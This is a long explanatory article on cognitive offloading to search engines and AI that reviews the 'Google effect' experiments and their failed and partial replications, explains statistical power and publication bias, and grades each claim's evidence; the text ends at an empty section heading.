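# How strong is the evidence on cognitive offloading to search engines and AI?

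## What is cognitive offloading, and what would show that it has a cost?

Cognitive offloading is the use of a physical action or an outside tool to reduce the mental work a task demands. A shopper who writes a list doesn't have to remember the items, someone who searches the web for the capital of Mongolia skips trying to recall it, and a student who asks a chatbot for a first draft skips much of the composing. The usual definition, from Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), also covers cases with no technology, such as tilting one's head to make sense of a rotated picture. Since 2011, many studies have reported that offloading impairs memory, learning or judgement. Some of the best-known findings have failed to replicate and others have never been retested, so each claim needs to be assessed separately.

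Some cognitive offloading, such as tilting the head or counting on one's fingers, leaves no lasting record. Most of the research concerns external stores, such as notes, saved files and reminders, which people can use later. People also use these stores when they don't need to. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work on a common laboratory task in which participants set more reminders than their unaided memory warranted, and financial incentives reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. If people use tools because they dislike effort, they may do so even when the effort would have taught them something.

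Chatbots have broadened the meaning of cognitive offloading. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* contrasts search engines, which take over memory, and calculators, which take over computation, with generative AI, which can also take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. Newer papers accordingly tend to drop "physical action" from the definition and refer to any external resource that lowers mental demands. The wider definition is reasonable, but it covers both forgetting a saved word list and having a chatbot write an essay, and a result about the first may not hold for the second.

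### Transactive memory

The idea that one person's memory can extend into someone else's came from social psychology. *Cognitive interdependence in close relationships* (Wegner, Giuliano and Hertel, 1985) took up the old notion of a "group mind". Daniel Wegner used the term "transactive memory" for a system shared by couples and groups, in which each member knows some things and also knows who knows the rest. For example, if one partner keeps track of the bills and the other knows the way on trips, neither has to learn both.

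In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) tested the idea on 59 dating couples. They randomly assigned people to work with their own partner or with a stranger of the opposite sex. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences, each with an underlined item from one of seven categories, such as food, history or television. The experimenters told some pairs which person should learn which categories and gave the others no such instructions. Everyone then wrote down, alone, what they could recall. Without assigned categories, couples recalled an average of 31.40 different items between them and strangers 27.64. With assigned categories, strangers recalled more, averaging 30.14 items to the couples' 23.75. (A few lines later the paper gives the strangers' averages as 25.43 and 30.78, without explanation.) Wegner and colleagues concluded that couples already had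 a tacit division of labour, which the assigned one disrupted.

The statistical evidence for the reversal was strong. The evidence for the couples' advantage when no division was imposed was weaker. It passed only a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and Wegner and colleagues called it "not particularly robust". In that same condition, people sitting beside their own partner individually recalled more items (18.90) than people sitting beside a stranger (16.31), so the experiment did not find that having a partner to rely on reduces what a person remembers.

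Later papers applied the theory well beyond this evidence. The 2011 paper on the "Google effect" used it as a framework, and Ward (2013), in *One with the Cloud*, argued that the internet's speed and reach make it more like a human partner than like a book or a filing cabinet. Citing the 1985 chapter, Ward also writes that partners in real couples remembered overwhelmingly different items, and takes this as a sign of efficient sharing. But strangers in the 1991 experiment also remembered mostly different items. Across all pairs, an average of 22.88 items were recalled by only one person and 5.28 by both. A 2018 review, *Transactive memory in small, intimate groups*, still listed as a core problem how to measure whether a group's memory is anything more than its members' memories.

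### Five claims that often run together

"Offloading has a cost" can mean several things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | What a study has to compare |
|---|---|
| The tool improves performance while it is there | The same task with and without the tool |
| People remember less of what they offloaded | Later memory for stored material and for material people had to keep in their heads |
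| People misjudge what they know | People's estimates of their own knowledge and their actual scores, among users and non-users of the tool |
| People do worse on an unassisted test of what they practised with the tool | Tool-free scores after practice with the tool and after practice without it |
| Long use weakens general abilities | Performance on tasks the tool never touched, before and after months or years, in users and similar non-users |

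Offloading can improve performance on a task while weakening memory of its content. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so students could either memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back, which counted as offloading. Half the students had to wait two seconds each time they looked at the original arrangement. Those who could look without waiting did so more often (3.61 times per arrangement against 2.31) and finished sooner (49 seconds against 55, excluding waits), with no more errors. On a surprise memory test afterwards, they put 5.91 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.07 for the students who had to wait.

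This is good evidence that offloading speeds up the work and weakens memory for the offloaded material, but it is very little evidence about its effect on memory as an ability. In a third experiment in the same paper, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some students to copy only one picture per look, the most offloading the task allows. Those not warned of a later test placed 1.84 pictures correctly, while those warned placed 4.18, not far below the 4.69 and 5.18 of students who could copy as they liked. A warning could hardly have repaired a damaged memory, so it is more likely that the unwarned students had never tried to learn the pictures.

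Misjudging one's own knowledge is another separate effect. People can forget what a file contains and know they have forgotten it, or know a good deal and still claim to know more than they do. A memory score alone cannot show how accurately people judge what they know.

The claim about unassisted tests is about what people retain from practising with a tool. If people do worse when an experimenter takes the tool away, that may show only that the tool was helping, so their unaided performance should be compared with that of people who practised without it. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, distinguish these transfer effects from incidental side effects on memory and note that offloading research has rarely studied transfer. In their first experiment, 137 students planned routes on paper maps. Some trained with a pen they could use to mark up the map while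 thinking, and others trained without one. All then did one block of maps under their training conditions and one with pen access reversed. This design allows the unaided routes of students who trained with the pen to be compared with those of students who trained without it. The same distinction applies to chatbots. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, warn against mistaking a short-term gain in performance for learning, and reserve "durable learning" for skill that remains once the AI support is gone.

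The last claim is the most alarming and the hardest to test. It includes deskilling, which is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Deskilling is different from failing to learn, as when a student picks up little algebra in an afternoon with a chatbot. To show a loss, researchers need to know what people could do beforehand. To show that the loss is general, they also need to test people on tasks unlike those the tool performed. Florean and colleagues call concerns about long-term harm "currently mainly speculative".

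Writers easily move from one claim about offloading to another. Within two paragraphs, *Outsourcing cognition* goes from the finding that people remember less of the information they expect a device to store, to a link between heavy use of AI answers and shallow learning, to learners giving up the pursuit of expertise. Each claim may be right, but the second doesn't follow from the first, nor the third from the second.

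Even a well-established loss of memory need not be harmful on balance. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* aptly describes offloading as "a behavior, not an impairment". A shopper who forgets what is on a list is no worse off unless the list gets lost too. In some experiments, after saving one list of words, people remembered the next list better and did better at arithmetic. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) looked for similar gains in seven preregistered experiments on screenshots, with 892 students in all. It found a pronounced loss of memory for the captured pictures and no consistent benefit elsewhere. Whether offloading is worthwhile therefore depends on what people do with the effort they save and whether they will ever need the material without the device.

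### Surveys, trials and repeat studies

Much of the evidence on AI comes from questionnaires. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* reports that Chinese college students who say they offload more to AI also report more dependence on it and less monitoring of their own thinking. The paper cautions that this does not make offloading good or bad. Offloading might weaken self-monitoring, students who monitor themselves less might turn to a chatbot sooner, or a third factor such as time pressure could cause both. Surveying more students would not distinguish between these explanations.

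In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the groups differ systematically only in that, and any later difference larger than luck would produce must come from the tool. The picture-copying experiment provides both correlational and randomised evidence. Within each group, students who looked back more often remembered much less. An exploratory analysis based on that correlation implied that the extra looking would reduce recall by about two pictures, but the difference between the randomised groups was 1.16. One plausible reason the correlation gave a larger estimate is that people with poorer memories look back more to begin with.

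Another difficulty for surveys is that the tendency to offload may not be a single trait. Meyerhoff and colleagues gave 65 students two standard offloading tasks on two consecutive days. Each student's behaviour was consistent from one day to the next, but students who offloaded heavily in one task were no more likely to do so in the other. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate correlation but could have missed a weak one. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any single score meant to measure a person's reliance on tools.

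Most trials last an hour or a few weeks, and the participants are often students. It would be difficult to keep a control group away from search engines for ten years, so the claim about long-term use depends heavily on surveys.

Even a careful trial can produce a misleading result by chance, so other researchers need to repeat it. A direct replication keeps the method as close to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. Grinschgl and colleagues describe their first experiment as a conceptual replication, because it replaced the coloured squares of earlier studies with pictures of everyday objects and added a delay before the memory test. A successful conceptual replication shows that a finding extends beyond one set of materials. If it fails, however, the change of method might be the reason, so direct replications are better evidence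 of whether the original effect exists at all.

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data. It stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked, or at least lets readers detect it. Researchers sometimes still have to change their plans. When the pandemic closed their laboratory, Meyerhoff and colleagues could no longer follow their plan to replace participants whose data were unusable, so they changed their rule for excluding data and reported the change. Without the registered plan, readers could not have told that the rule had changed.

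### How many people a study needs

Studies of offloading measure different things, such as seconds, pictures and exam marks, so their results are usually compared using the effect size d. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of scores within the groups. A similar measure, g, adds a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the picture-copying experiment, the difference of 1.16 pictures, divided by a spread of about 2.9, gives a d of 0.4. This means that if one student were picked at random from each group, the student from the better group would score higher about 61 times in 100.

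Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. "Detects" here means that the result is statistically significant: if there were no effect, chance would produce a difference this large in fewer than 5% of studies. For two separate groups of equal size, a simple rule gives the number of people needed in each for 80% power:

n ≈ 16 / d²

With n people per group, the observed d varies between runs of a study with a standard error of about √(2/n). It must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen in four out of five runs, the true d must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The true d must therefore be 2.8 standard errors, so d = 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives 15.7/d², which rounds to the rule's 16/d².

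By this rule, detecting a medium effect of 0.5 takes 64 people in each group, and detecting a small effect of 0.2 takes 400. Grinschgl and colleagues had 86 per group because they wanted 90% power for a medium effect. The couples experiment had about 15 pairs in each of its four conditions, enough for 80% power only if the true effect was around 1.0, which is very large for this field. The rule does not apply to studies in which every participant does the task both ways, because each person is then compared with themselves. For their first screenshot experiment, Fabrizio and colleagues calculated that 26 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.58, whereas two separate groups would have needed nearly 50 each.

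Small studies have low statistical power, so they often miss real effects. With 20 people per group, a study will miss a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations about two times in three, so a null result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect.

The other drawback of small studies is that their significant results tend to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and a laboratory tests 20 people per group. The standard error is then about 0.32, and the observed effect must reach roughly 0.64 to be significant, so a significant result cannot be accurate. About one run in ten will reach significance by chance, and the average effect in those runs is close to 0.8, four times the true one. With 400 people per group, the threshold drops to 0.14, and a significant result can be close to the true value.

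Publication bias tends to make effects look larger in the literature than they are. Journals and researchers publish positive results more readily than null ones, so if ten laboratories run the same small study, the literature may contain the one that found a "large" effect and none of the nine that did not. Averaging the published studies does not correct this when the missing ones all found little or no effect. Publication bias also explains why a larger replication usually finds a smaller effect than the original study did, even when the original was done honestly and the effect is real.

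### Four grades of evidence

From here on, four plain grades mark how far the evidence for a claim has got.

- *Replicated*: independent teams have repeated the test with enough people to detect the effect, at least one of them by direct replication, and most found it in the same direction.
- *Supported but limited*: at least one randomised study of adequate size found the effect, preferably with a preregistered plan, but the support comes from a single team, task or kind of participant, or later studies disagree about when the effect appears.
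- *Preliminary*: the evidence is a small experiment that nobody has repeated, a correlation from a survey, or a measure that stands in for the outcome people care about.
- *Not supported*: tests with enough power have looked for the effect and failed to find it, or the studies that people cite for the claim tested a different one. The claim may still turn out to be true.

Grades apply to individual claims rather than whole papers, because a paper can contain one finding that others have replicated and another that nobody has managed to replicate.

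## Did the "Google effect" replicate?

The "Google effect" is the reported tendency to remember less of what one expects to be able to look up later. The idea comes from *Google Effects on Memory*, a 2011 paper in *Science* by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who ran four experiments. They concluded from the first that hard questions make people think of computers, but two later attempts to repeat it failed. They concluded from the second that people recall less of what they believe a computer has saved, which another laboratory reproduced, but only under one condition. They concluded from the third that people recognise saved statements less well but are better at remembering that the computer saved them, and from the fourth that people remember where a fact is stored better than the fact itself. Apparently no one has repeated either of these last two experiments.

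No one looked anything up online in any of the experiments. In three, people typed trivia into a computer that supposedly saved or erased it, and in the other they pressed keys to identify the colours of words. The British Psychological Society noted in its report on the paper that notebooks or friends might have produced similar results. Columbia, Sparrow's own university, nevertheless presented the findings as facts about the internet in its announcement, *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google*.

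### Computer words after hard questions

Sparrow and colleagues' first experiment tested whether people who can't answer a question start thinking about computers. Asking them outright would have put the idea into their heads, so the researchers used a modified Stroop task, in which people see ordinary words printed in blue or red and press a key for the colour as fast as they can. A word connected with something already on their minds should catch their attention and delay the key press.

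Harvard undergraduates answered one block of easy yes/no trivia questions and one block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block they did the colour task while holding a six-digit number in memory. Eight of the words in the task were related to computers (Google, browser, modem) and 16 were not (piano, hammer, Nike). After the hard questions, students took an average of 712 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 591 to the others, a gap of 121. After the easy questions, the gap was 44 milliseconds (603 against 559).

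Computer words might be slower for many reasons, so the argument depends on the gap growing after hard questions, which statisticians call an interaction. In the main text, Sparrow and colleagues tested the interaction on only four of the words: the search engines Google and Yahoo, and the consumer brands Target and Nike. For these, the gap grew from 54 to 204 milliseconds, and the interaction was significant.

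Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from the two journals and found a significant effect in the original direction for 13 of them. The colour task, Experiment 1 of the 2011 paper, was not one of the 13. The team chose it because their rule was to take the first study in each paper that reported a significant effect, not because they considered it central to the paper.

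The replication team asked the original authors for materials and comments but heard nothing before collecting data (Wegner, the senior author, had died in 2013), so they programmed the task from the published description. The original effect, the gap between computer words and other words after hard questions, corresponds to a correlation coefficient (r) of 0.368, where 0 means no effect. Camerer and colleagues found an r of 0.110 with 104 people and 0.050 after adding more participants, for a total of 234. Neither result was significant. The larger sample gave 81% power to detect an effect half the original size, less than the planned 90%, because the 2011 paper had misreported its sample size. The 95% confidence interval for the final result is roughly −0.08 to 0.18, so a small effect is still possible, but one even half as large as the original is unlikely. Researchers trading in a prediction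 market before the results were known put the chance of a successful replication at 51%.

Sparrow responded after the results came out. The original students had memorised a new six-digit number before every word, whereas the replication gave people one number for a whole block. The replication also showed each word twice per block, which Sparrow argued strongly against. The original data dated from 2006, when the computer words included Altavista, Lycos and Netscape. Sparrow recommended using newer words, preferably about phones, and testing them beforehand. Camerer and colleagues reanalysed only the first 24 trials and still found no effect. They thought it implausible that the memory load explained the different results, but they could not rule it out.

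Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, designed a new version of the experiment to address these objections. The participants were 117 students, friends and relatives in Berlin. They memorised a new number before each word and saw no word more than once. The computer words were current ones, such as Whatsapp, Spotify and WLAN. Before the experiment, 31 other people rated how much they agreed that each word made them think of the internet, from 1 (strongest agreement) to 5 (strongest disagreement). The computer words averaged 1.06 and the others 4.94.

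The predicted pattern did not appear. After hard questions, people took 821 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 825 to respond to the others. After easy questions, they took 901 and 830. The gap was larger after easy questions, the opposite of what Sparrow and colleagues had found, but this reversal could easily be due to chance. These figures come from the 89 participants aged 44 or younger. Hesselmann had not planned an age limit but added one, and disclosed it, because the original participants were undergraduates. The limit did not change the conclusion, since the full sample gave even stronger evidence against the effect.

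Hesselmann measured that evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 5.07 in favour of no effect, meaning the data were about five times more likely if hard questions made no difference than if they had an effect of unknown size, with small effects assumed to be more probable than huge ones. This is moderate evidence. The odds against the effect also depend on how plausible it was to begin with, so they are not necessarily five to one. With all 117 people included, the factor was 9.31. With unusually slow and fast responses removed, it fell to 3.74 and the difference leaned slightly in the predicted direction, which suggests that the measure is noisy. Among the 57 people who said they would normally look up a hard question online, the factor was 5.01.

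With 89 people, this study had about a 70% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one for the four selected words, so on its own it could have missed a real effect. But a larger replication had already failed, and this study changed the features that Sparrow had blamed for that failure.

Hesselmann also found problems in the 2011 paper's statistics. The supplement lists 46 participants, but the degrees of freedom printed for the t-tests, which depend on sample size, imply 69. The original authors first confirmed 46, then said it was 69 after the replication appeared. Some of the printed degrees of freedom are wrong under either number.

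The choice of the four words is a more serious problem. Sparrow and colleagues gave no reason for it, and a reader can't tell whether they chose before or after seeing the data. Each student saw each word once per block, so the averages for Google and Yahoo rest on a couple of key presses per student. With measurements that noisy, someone free to choose among the words could easily find a pair that showed the expected effect. The supplement reports that the interaction also held for the remaining words, with a higher F (9.49) than for the selected four. (F compares the differences between conditions with the random variation in the data, and larger values are stronger evidence of a difference.) Hesselmann found this hard to reconcile with the averages, which show the gap growing far more for the selected words. The two results could both be correct, because an average over more words is less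 noisy, but only the raw data could settle the question. According to the 2011 paper, the data are available from Sparrow. Hesselmann wrote in March 2019 for further details of the design but got no reply.

Word frequency may also explain why responses to computer words were slower even after easy questions, because people read rare words more slowly than common ones. Sparrow and colleagues wrote that they had matched their words for frequency, but Hesselmann found neither "Google" nor "Altavista" in the word corpus they cited.

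By the grades set out earlier, the claim that hard questions automatically bring computers to mind is *not supported*. This does not mean the "Google effect" as a whole failed, though writers often report it that way. The colour task did not test memory for facts. People might forget what they had saved even if hard questions never made them think of Google, and the reverse is equally possible.

### Saved or erased

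Most people who speak of the Google effect have Experiment 2 in mind. Participants read 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", and typed each into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed and half believed it would erase it. Within each half, Sparrow and colleagues asked only some participants to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many statements as they could.

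| | Believed erased | Believed saved |
|---|---|---|
| No request to remember | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Asked to remember | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The figures are the proportions of statements recalled. People who thought the computer had erased what they typed recalled about 12 of the 40 statements, and people who thought the computer had saved it recalled about 8.

The request to remember made no significant difference, and the averages were slightly lower with it. The request would be expected to help if people forget saved material simply because they don't try to learn it. In the picture-copying experiment by Grinschgl and colleagues, a warning about the test more than doubled what the heaviest offloaders remembered. Sparrow and colleagues cited older research in which instructions to learn had little effect. But with only 30 people asked to remember and 30 not asked, their experiment could reliably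 detect only a large benefit, so it is weak evidence that trying doesn't help.

The printed statistics have a problem here too. Sparrow and colleagues report F(3, 56) = 2.80, which is just significant, as evidence that the groups differed. F compares the variation between the four group averages with the variation among people within the groups. The 56 means the four groups had 60 people in total. If each group had 15, F can be recalculated from the printed averages and standard deviations (0.04 and 0.07 for the two erased groups, 0.07 and 0.09 for the two saved ones).

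The average of the four means is 0.2525, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.009675. So:

Between groups: 15 × 0.009675 / 3 = 0.0484

Within groups: (0.04² + 0.07² + 0.07² + 0.09²) / 4 = 0.0049

F = 0.0484 / 0.0049 ≈ 9.9

That is more than three times the reported value. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because F would still be about 7 even if every printed figure had been rounded in the way that would most narrow the gap. So either at least one of the printed numbers is wrong or the groups were far from equal in size, and the paper does not give enough information to tell which.

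The discrepancy casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. The averages and standard deviations as printed give a d of about 1.4 for saved against erased, which would be very large. If instead the averages and the F are right, the standard deviations must have been nearly twice as large as printed, and d falls to about 0.7. The difference would still be significant, but the original experiment isn't a reliable source for a precise effect size.

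According to KQED, many researchers at one conference said they had failed to replicate the finding that people remember deleted information better than saved information. These remarks are weak evidence because they came without sample sizes or methods to examine, but they may reveal failed replications that went unpublished because of publication bias.

Schooler and Storm (2021) found that the effect depended on whether participants had seen the computer save information reliably, which may explain some of the trouble replicating it. Before the main task, one group had a practice phase in which saving worked. According to The Hechinger Report, they took a practice quiz in which they could consult the trivia they had saved. For another group, the practice phase showed that saving was unreliable. The first group later remembered more of what the computer had deleted than of what it had saved,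 as in the original study, but the second group did not. A second experiment repeated the reliable condition with statements on ten different topics and found the effect again.

This makes sense, since somebody who has just watched a computer lose a file has every reason to learn the next statement. It also fits offloading better than a simple loss of memory, because people seem to adjust their effort to how far they trust the store. McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* raises the fair objection that the original experiment had no practice run, so the effect should not need one now. (Sparrow and colleagues do describe a practice trial for their third experiment, but not for their second.) One answer is that Schooler and Storm compared trust with distrust. Their result shows that distrust can remove the effect, but it doesn't quite show that people need a demonstration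 before they will trust a computer at all. The original participants may have trusted the computer without one. The original result may also have been partly luck.

The choice of trivia might also matter, since few people have much use for facts like Antarctica's dialling code, which was on the original list. A student thesis mentioned by McGill University found that interest in a statement made no important difference, but with only 20 participants it was unlikely to detect a moderate one.

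The claim that people recall less of what they believe a computer has saved is *supported but limited*. Two laboratories have found this effect, and the screenshot experiments by Fabrizio and colleagues also support it with different material. However, the effect depends on people trusting the computer to keep the information, and the evidence from typed trivia is still modest for such a famous finding.

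### Remembering where instead of what

The most quoted idea in the 2011 paper is that people now remember where to find information rather than the information itself. It rests mainly on Experiments 3 and 4, which are the least examined.

In Experiment 3, 28 people (judging by the printed degrees of freedom) typed 30 trivia statements. After each statement, the computer displayed one of three messages, each used for a third of the statements: the entry had been saved, it had been saved in a folder with a bland name such as FACTS or ITEMS, or it had been erased. Participants then saw all 30 statements again, half of them with a changed name or date, and answered three questions about each. The table gives the proportion of correct answers.

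| Question | Erased | Saved, no folder named | Saved in a named folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this exactly what you read? | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Was it saved or erased? | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Which folder was it saved in? | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The first row agrees with Experiment 2, although the differences are small and everyone did well. The reported p-value of "less than 0.03" does not match the printed test, F(1, 27) = 4.01, which gives a p-value of about 0.055, just short of significance. Three conditions and 28 people would ordinarily give 2 and 54 degrees of freedom, and with those the p-value is about 0.024.

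Sparrow and colleagues interpreted the second row as evidence that saving a statement strengthens the memory that it is available. A simpler explanation is that participants may have answered "saved" when unsure, which was a good guess because the computer had saved two thirds of the statements. Guessing this way would raise the score for saved statements and lower it for erased ones, even if participants remembered both equally well. They answered "saved" for 61% to 66% of the saved statements and for 49% of the erased ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, but we can't conclude from the table that they remembered the saved ones better.

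The result in the third row goes against the paper's main idea. For statements in a named folder, people picked the right folder less than a quarter of the time. That is only a little better than the 14% or so expected from guessing, since they had about seven answers to choose from, including "no specific folder" and "erased". Sparrow and colleagues compared this to knowing that a file is somewhere on a computer but having to search for it.

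In Experiment 4, by contrast, people seemed to remember where statements were saved better than the statements themselves. This time the computer saved every statement in a folder, and 32 people had ten minutes to write down as many statements as they could. They recalled 23%, then answered questions such as "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?" and named the right folder 49% of the time.

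The comparison is uneven because the folder question contained a cue, the ostrich, while participants had to recall the statements without one. The few folder names were also repeated many times, whereas every statement was different. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged both points. A fair test would have cued both kinds of memory, or neither, and used as many folders as statements. The experiment also had no erased condition, so it could not show that saving shifts memory from the fact to its location. People might remember repeated folder names better than single sentences regardless of whether they expect the file to be saved.

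Sparrow and colleagues tried to account for the cue by sorting the answers into four kinds. People recalled both statement and folder for 17% of the items, the statement alone for 11%, the folder alone for 30%, and neither for 38%. These figures add up to 96%, and the first two imply that people recalled 28% of the statements, not 23%. Because "folder alone" was much more common than "both", they concluded that people remember where to find something when they have forgotten what it was, but not when they remember the information itself.

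But people had forgotten most of the statements, so there were many more chances to remember the folder alone. They knew the folder for about 61% of the statements they recalled (17 out of 28) and about 44% of those they had forgotten (30 out of 68). Using the lower figure of 23% for the statements makes the difference larger. On these averages, people were more likely to remember where a fact was stored if they also remembered the fact. Memory for an event usually works this way, and the pattern is hard to reconcile with a trade-off between the two.

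There is no known direct replication of Experiment 3 or Experiment 4. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only one replication attempt for the whole 2011 paper, the failed one from 2018. The atlas is incomplete, since it omits both Hesselmann's study and Schooler and Storm's, so a replication of the later experiments may exist. Until one is found, the claim that people remember where to find information instead of the information itself is preliminary, the same word Sparrow and colleagues used for their evidence in 2011.

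### A meta-analysis of unlike things

A good meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, can settle questions that single experiments can't. Gong and Yang (2024) describe *Google effects on memory* as possibly the first on this subject. They selected 22 articles from 908 records, covering 35 comparisons and 30,889 participants aged 12 to 89. They describe the average effect as moderate and statistically significant but don't give the figure in the text.

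The average is hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of studies. Gong and Yang sorted them into five kinds and found the following results for each.

| Kind of outcome | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (demands on working memory) | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Cognitive measurement | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Patterns of behaviour | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
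| Cognitive self-esteem (confidence in one's own mind) | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Brain and body measurements | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

Gong and Yang's average does not measure the difference in recall between saved and erased statements. It includes outcomes such as greater confidence after searching the web and changes in brain activity, neither of which shows that someone has forgotten something. The studies they cite as examples of their categories include a comparison of reading exams on screen and on paper, and a smartphone memory-training programme for older adults.

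The individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38. At a d of 4.38, a person picked at random from one group would outscore a person picked at random from the other about 999 times in 1,000. An effect that large is a reason to check for errors in the study or the calculation. Because the effects vary so widely, the average also describes hardly any of the individual studies.

Some of the comparisons also came from the same or overlapping participants. Gong and Yang describe using an ordinary random-effects model, which treats every comparison as independent, so the results will look more certain than they are.

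Gong and Yang's check for publication bias was weak. They drew a funnel plot, which graphs each study's effect against its precision. The points should form a symmetrical funnel, because small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average. If small studies with disappointing results have stayed unpublished, one side of the funnel is missing. Gong and Yang saw "a certain degree of relative symmetry" and concluded that the bias was insignificant. They report no formal test, although they recommend such tests to future researchers. Because they excluded unpublished work, the null results that researchers mentioned at the conference could not have entered the average. They cite neither of the failed replications of Experiment 1.

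Several of Gong and Yang's conclusions do not follow from their meta-analysis. They write that North Americans are more susceptible than people elsewhere, based on a coefficient of −1.04. But they had defined positive values as a stronger Google effect, so a negative coefficient should mean a weaker one. They also write that the effect is more likely on phones than on computers and weaker in people who know more, but their table of moderators includes neither device nor prior knowledge. They then advise schools to strictly regulate students' use of mobile devices, which would need far better evidence. The meta-analysis does not change the grades of the separate claims.

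### How "digital amnesia" got its name

Newspapers and even research papers often call the Google effect "digital amnesia." According to McGill University, the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab coined the phrase after commissioning a series of surveys. The company defined it as forgetting information that you trust a device to store.

In its surveys, the company asked people whether they used their phones as a form of memory and whether they relied on them more than they used to, and many said yes. The company also reported that 58% of people used no antivirus software and only 29% backed up their devices. It warned that this put most people's "memories" at risk from loss, theft or attack, and it sold products that protect against some of those dangers.

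People may well answer such questions accurately, since most of those who keep phone numbers in a phone know that they do. But a survey of habits doesn't measure forgetting. Someone who can't recite a friend's number may never have learned it. "Amnesia" is also a medical word for losing memories or failing to form them, so it suggests an injury that nobody had checked for.

Later writing soon obscured the commercial origin of the term "digital amnesia". CoESPU (2018), a magazine from a police training centre run by the Italian Carabinieri, reported that "other researchers" had later given the Google effect this name, and cited Kaspersky Lab. This made a company's slogan look like a second, independent discovery of the same effect. By 2026, Fabrizio and colleagues had used the phrase in the title of their paper on screenshot experiments, which, unlike the surveys, tested what people remembered.

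## Do people remember less of what they store outside their heads?

People who expect to have their notes during a test but then lose access to them recall less than people who knew they wouldn't have them. In some experiments, they recall little more than half as much. This result is better supported than the 2011 finding on typed trivia, partly because the newer experiments let people use their notes several times before taking them away, which gives people a reason to rely on them.

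### Taking the list away

Most of the evidence comes from Evan Risko's laboratory at the University of Waterloo in Canada. *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability* (Kelly and Risko, 2022) reports an online experiment with 90 people and a repeat with 110 others, both preregistered. Participants saw 20 words one at a time, at their own pace, and typed each one into a growing list at the side of the screen. After the last word, the list disappeared for 15 seconds, then came back for a test in which participants had to type all the words they had seen and could copy them from the list. They did this three times, with new words each time. Before the fourth round, the researchers told half the participants that the list would not come back this time. It did not come back for the other half either, but they had no warning.

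| What people expected | What they had at the test | Words recalled, first experiment | Words recalled, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list | The list (first three rounds) | 97–98% | 98% |
| No list | No list | 47% | 43% |
| The list | No list | 24% | 26% |

The difference between the last two rows shows how much less people remembered when they relied on the store. The effect size (d) was 1.10 in the first experiment and 0.71 in the repeat. Both groups typed every word and made the same list but differed in what they expected, so neither the typing nor the existence of a stored copy can explain the loss.

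Kelly and Risko replaced 19 participants in the first experiment and 22 in the repeat, following rules they had registered. Most of them had recalled fewer than 80% of the words even with the list in front of them, and some may not have been using it. Leaving them out makes sense for studying people who rely on an external store, but the average person might lose less than these results suggest.

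Relying on an external store also impairs memory when the same people are tested both with and without the expectation of having it. *The effect of external store reliance on actual and predicted value-directed remembering* (Park, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered experiments with this design, with 60, 60 and 90 people. Half the words in each list earned 12 points if recalled and half earned 3. When people knew they would not have the list, they recalled more of the 12-point words than of the 3-point words, by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 14 in the second. When they expected to have the list, the differences were −2 and 4 percentage points, neither significant. People who lose a store they relied on may therefore remember its important entries no better than its trivial ones.

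The closest repetition outside Waterloo is from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, tested 40 students over Zoom and another 40 in the laboratory. They used two trusted lists instead of three and a longer final list (48 words), and had students count backwards for 30 seconds before each test. The drop in memory from offloading was very large, with a d of 2.28 over Zoom and 2.44 in the laboratory. With only 20 students per group, each figure is uncertain by about 0.8 in either direction, but even the low end is well above what Kelly and Risko found. The longer list or the experimenter's presence might account for this.

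Other laboratories have found similar losses with different tasks. Kelly and Risko cite an experiment by Eskritt and Ma in which people who could take notes on an array of pictures later remembered the pictures' locations less well without the notes. Grinschgl and colleagues found a similar loss in their picture-copying experiments, as did the two laboratories that worked with saved and erased trivia. The Jerusalem experiments kept the essential sequence, in which people trusted their lists and then lost them without warning. If one accepts them as direct replications, the claim that people recall less of what they expected to look up counts as *replicated*. However, one research group produced most of the withheld-list experiments.

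### Less effort while studying

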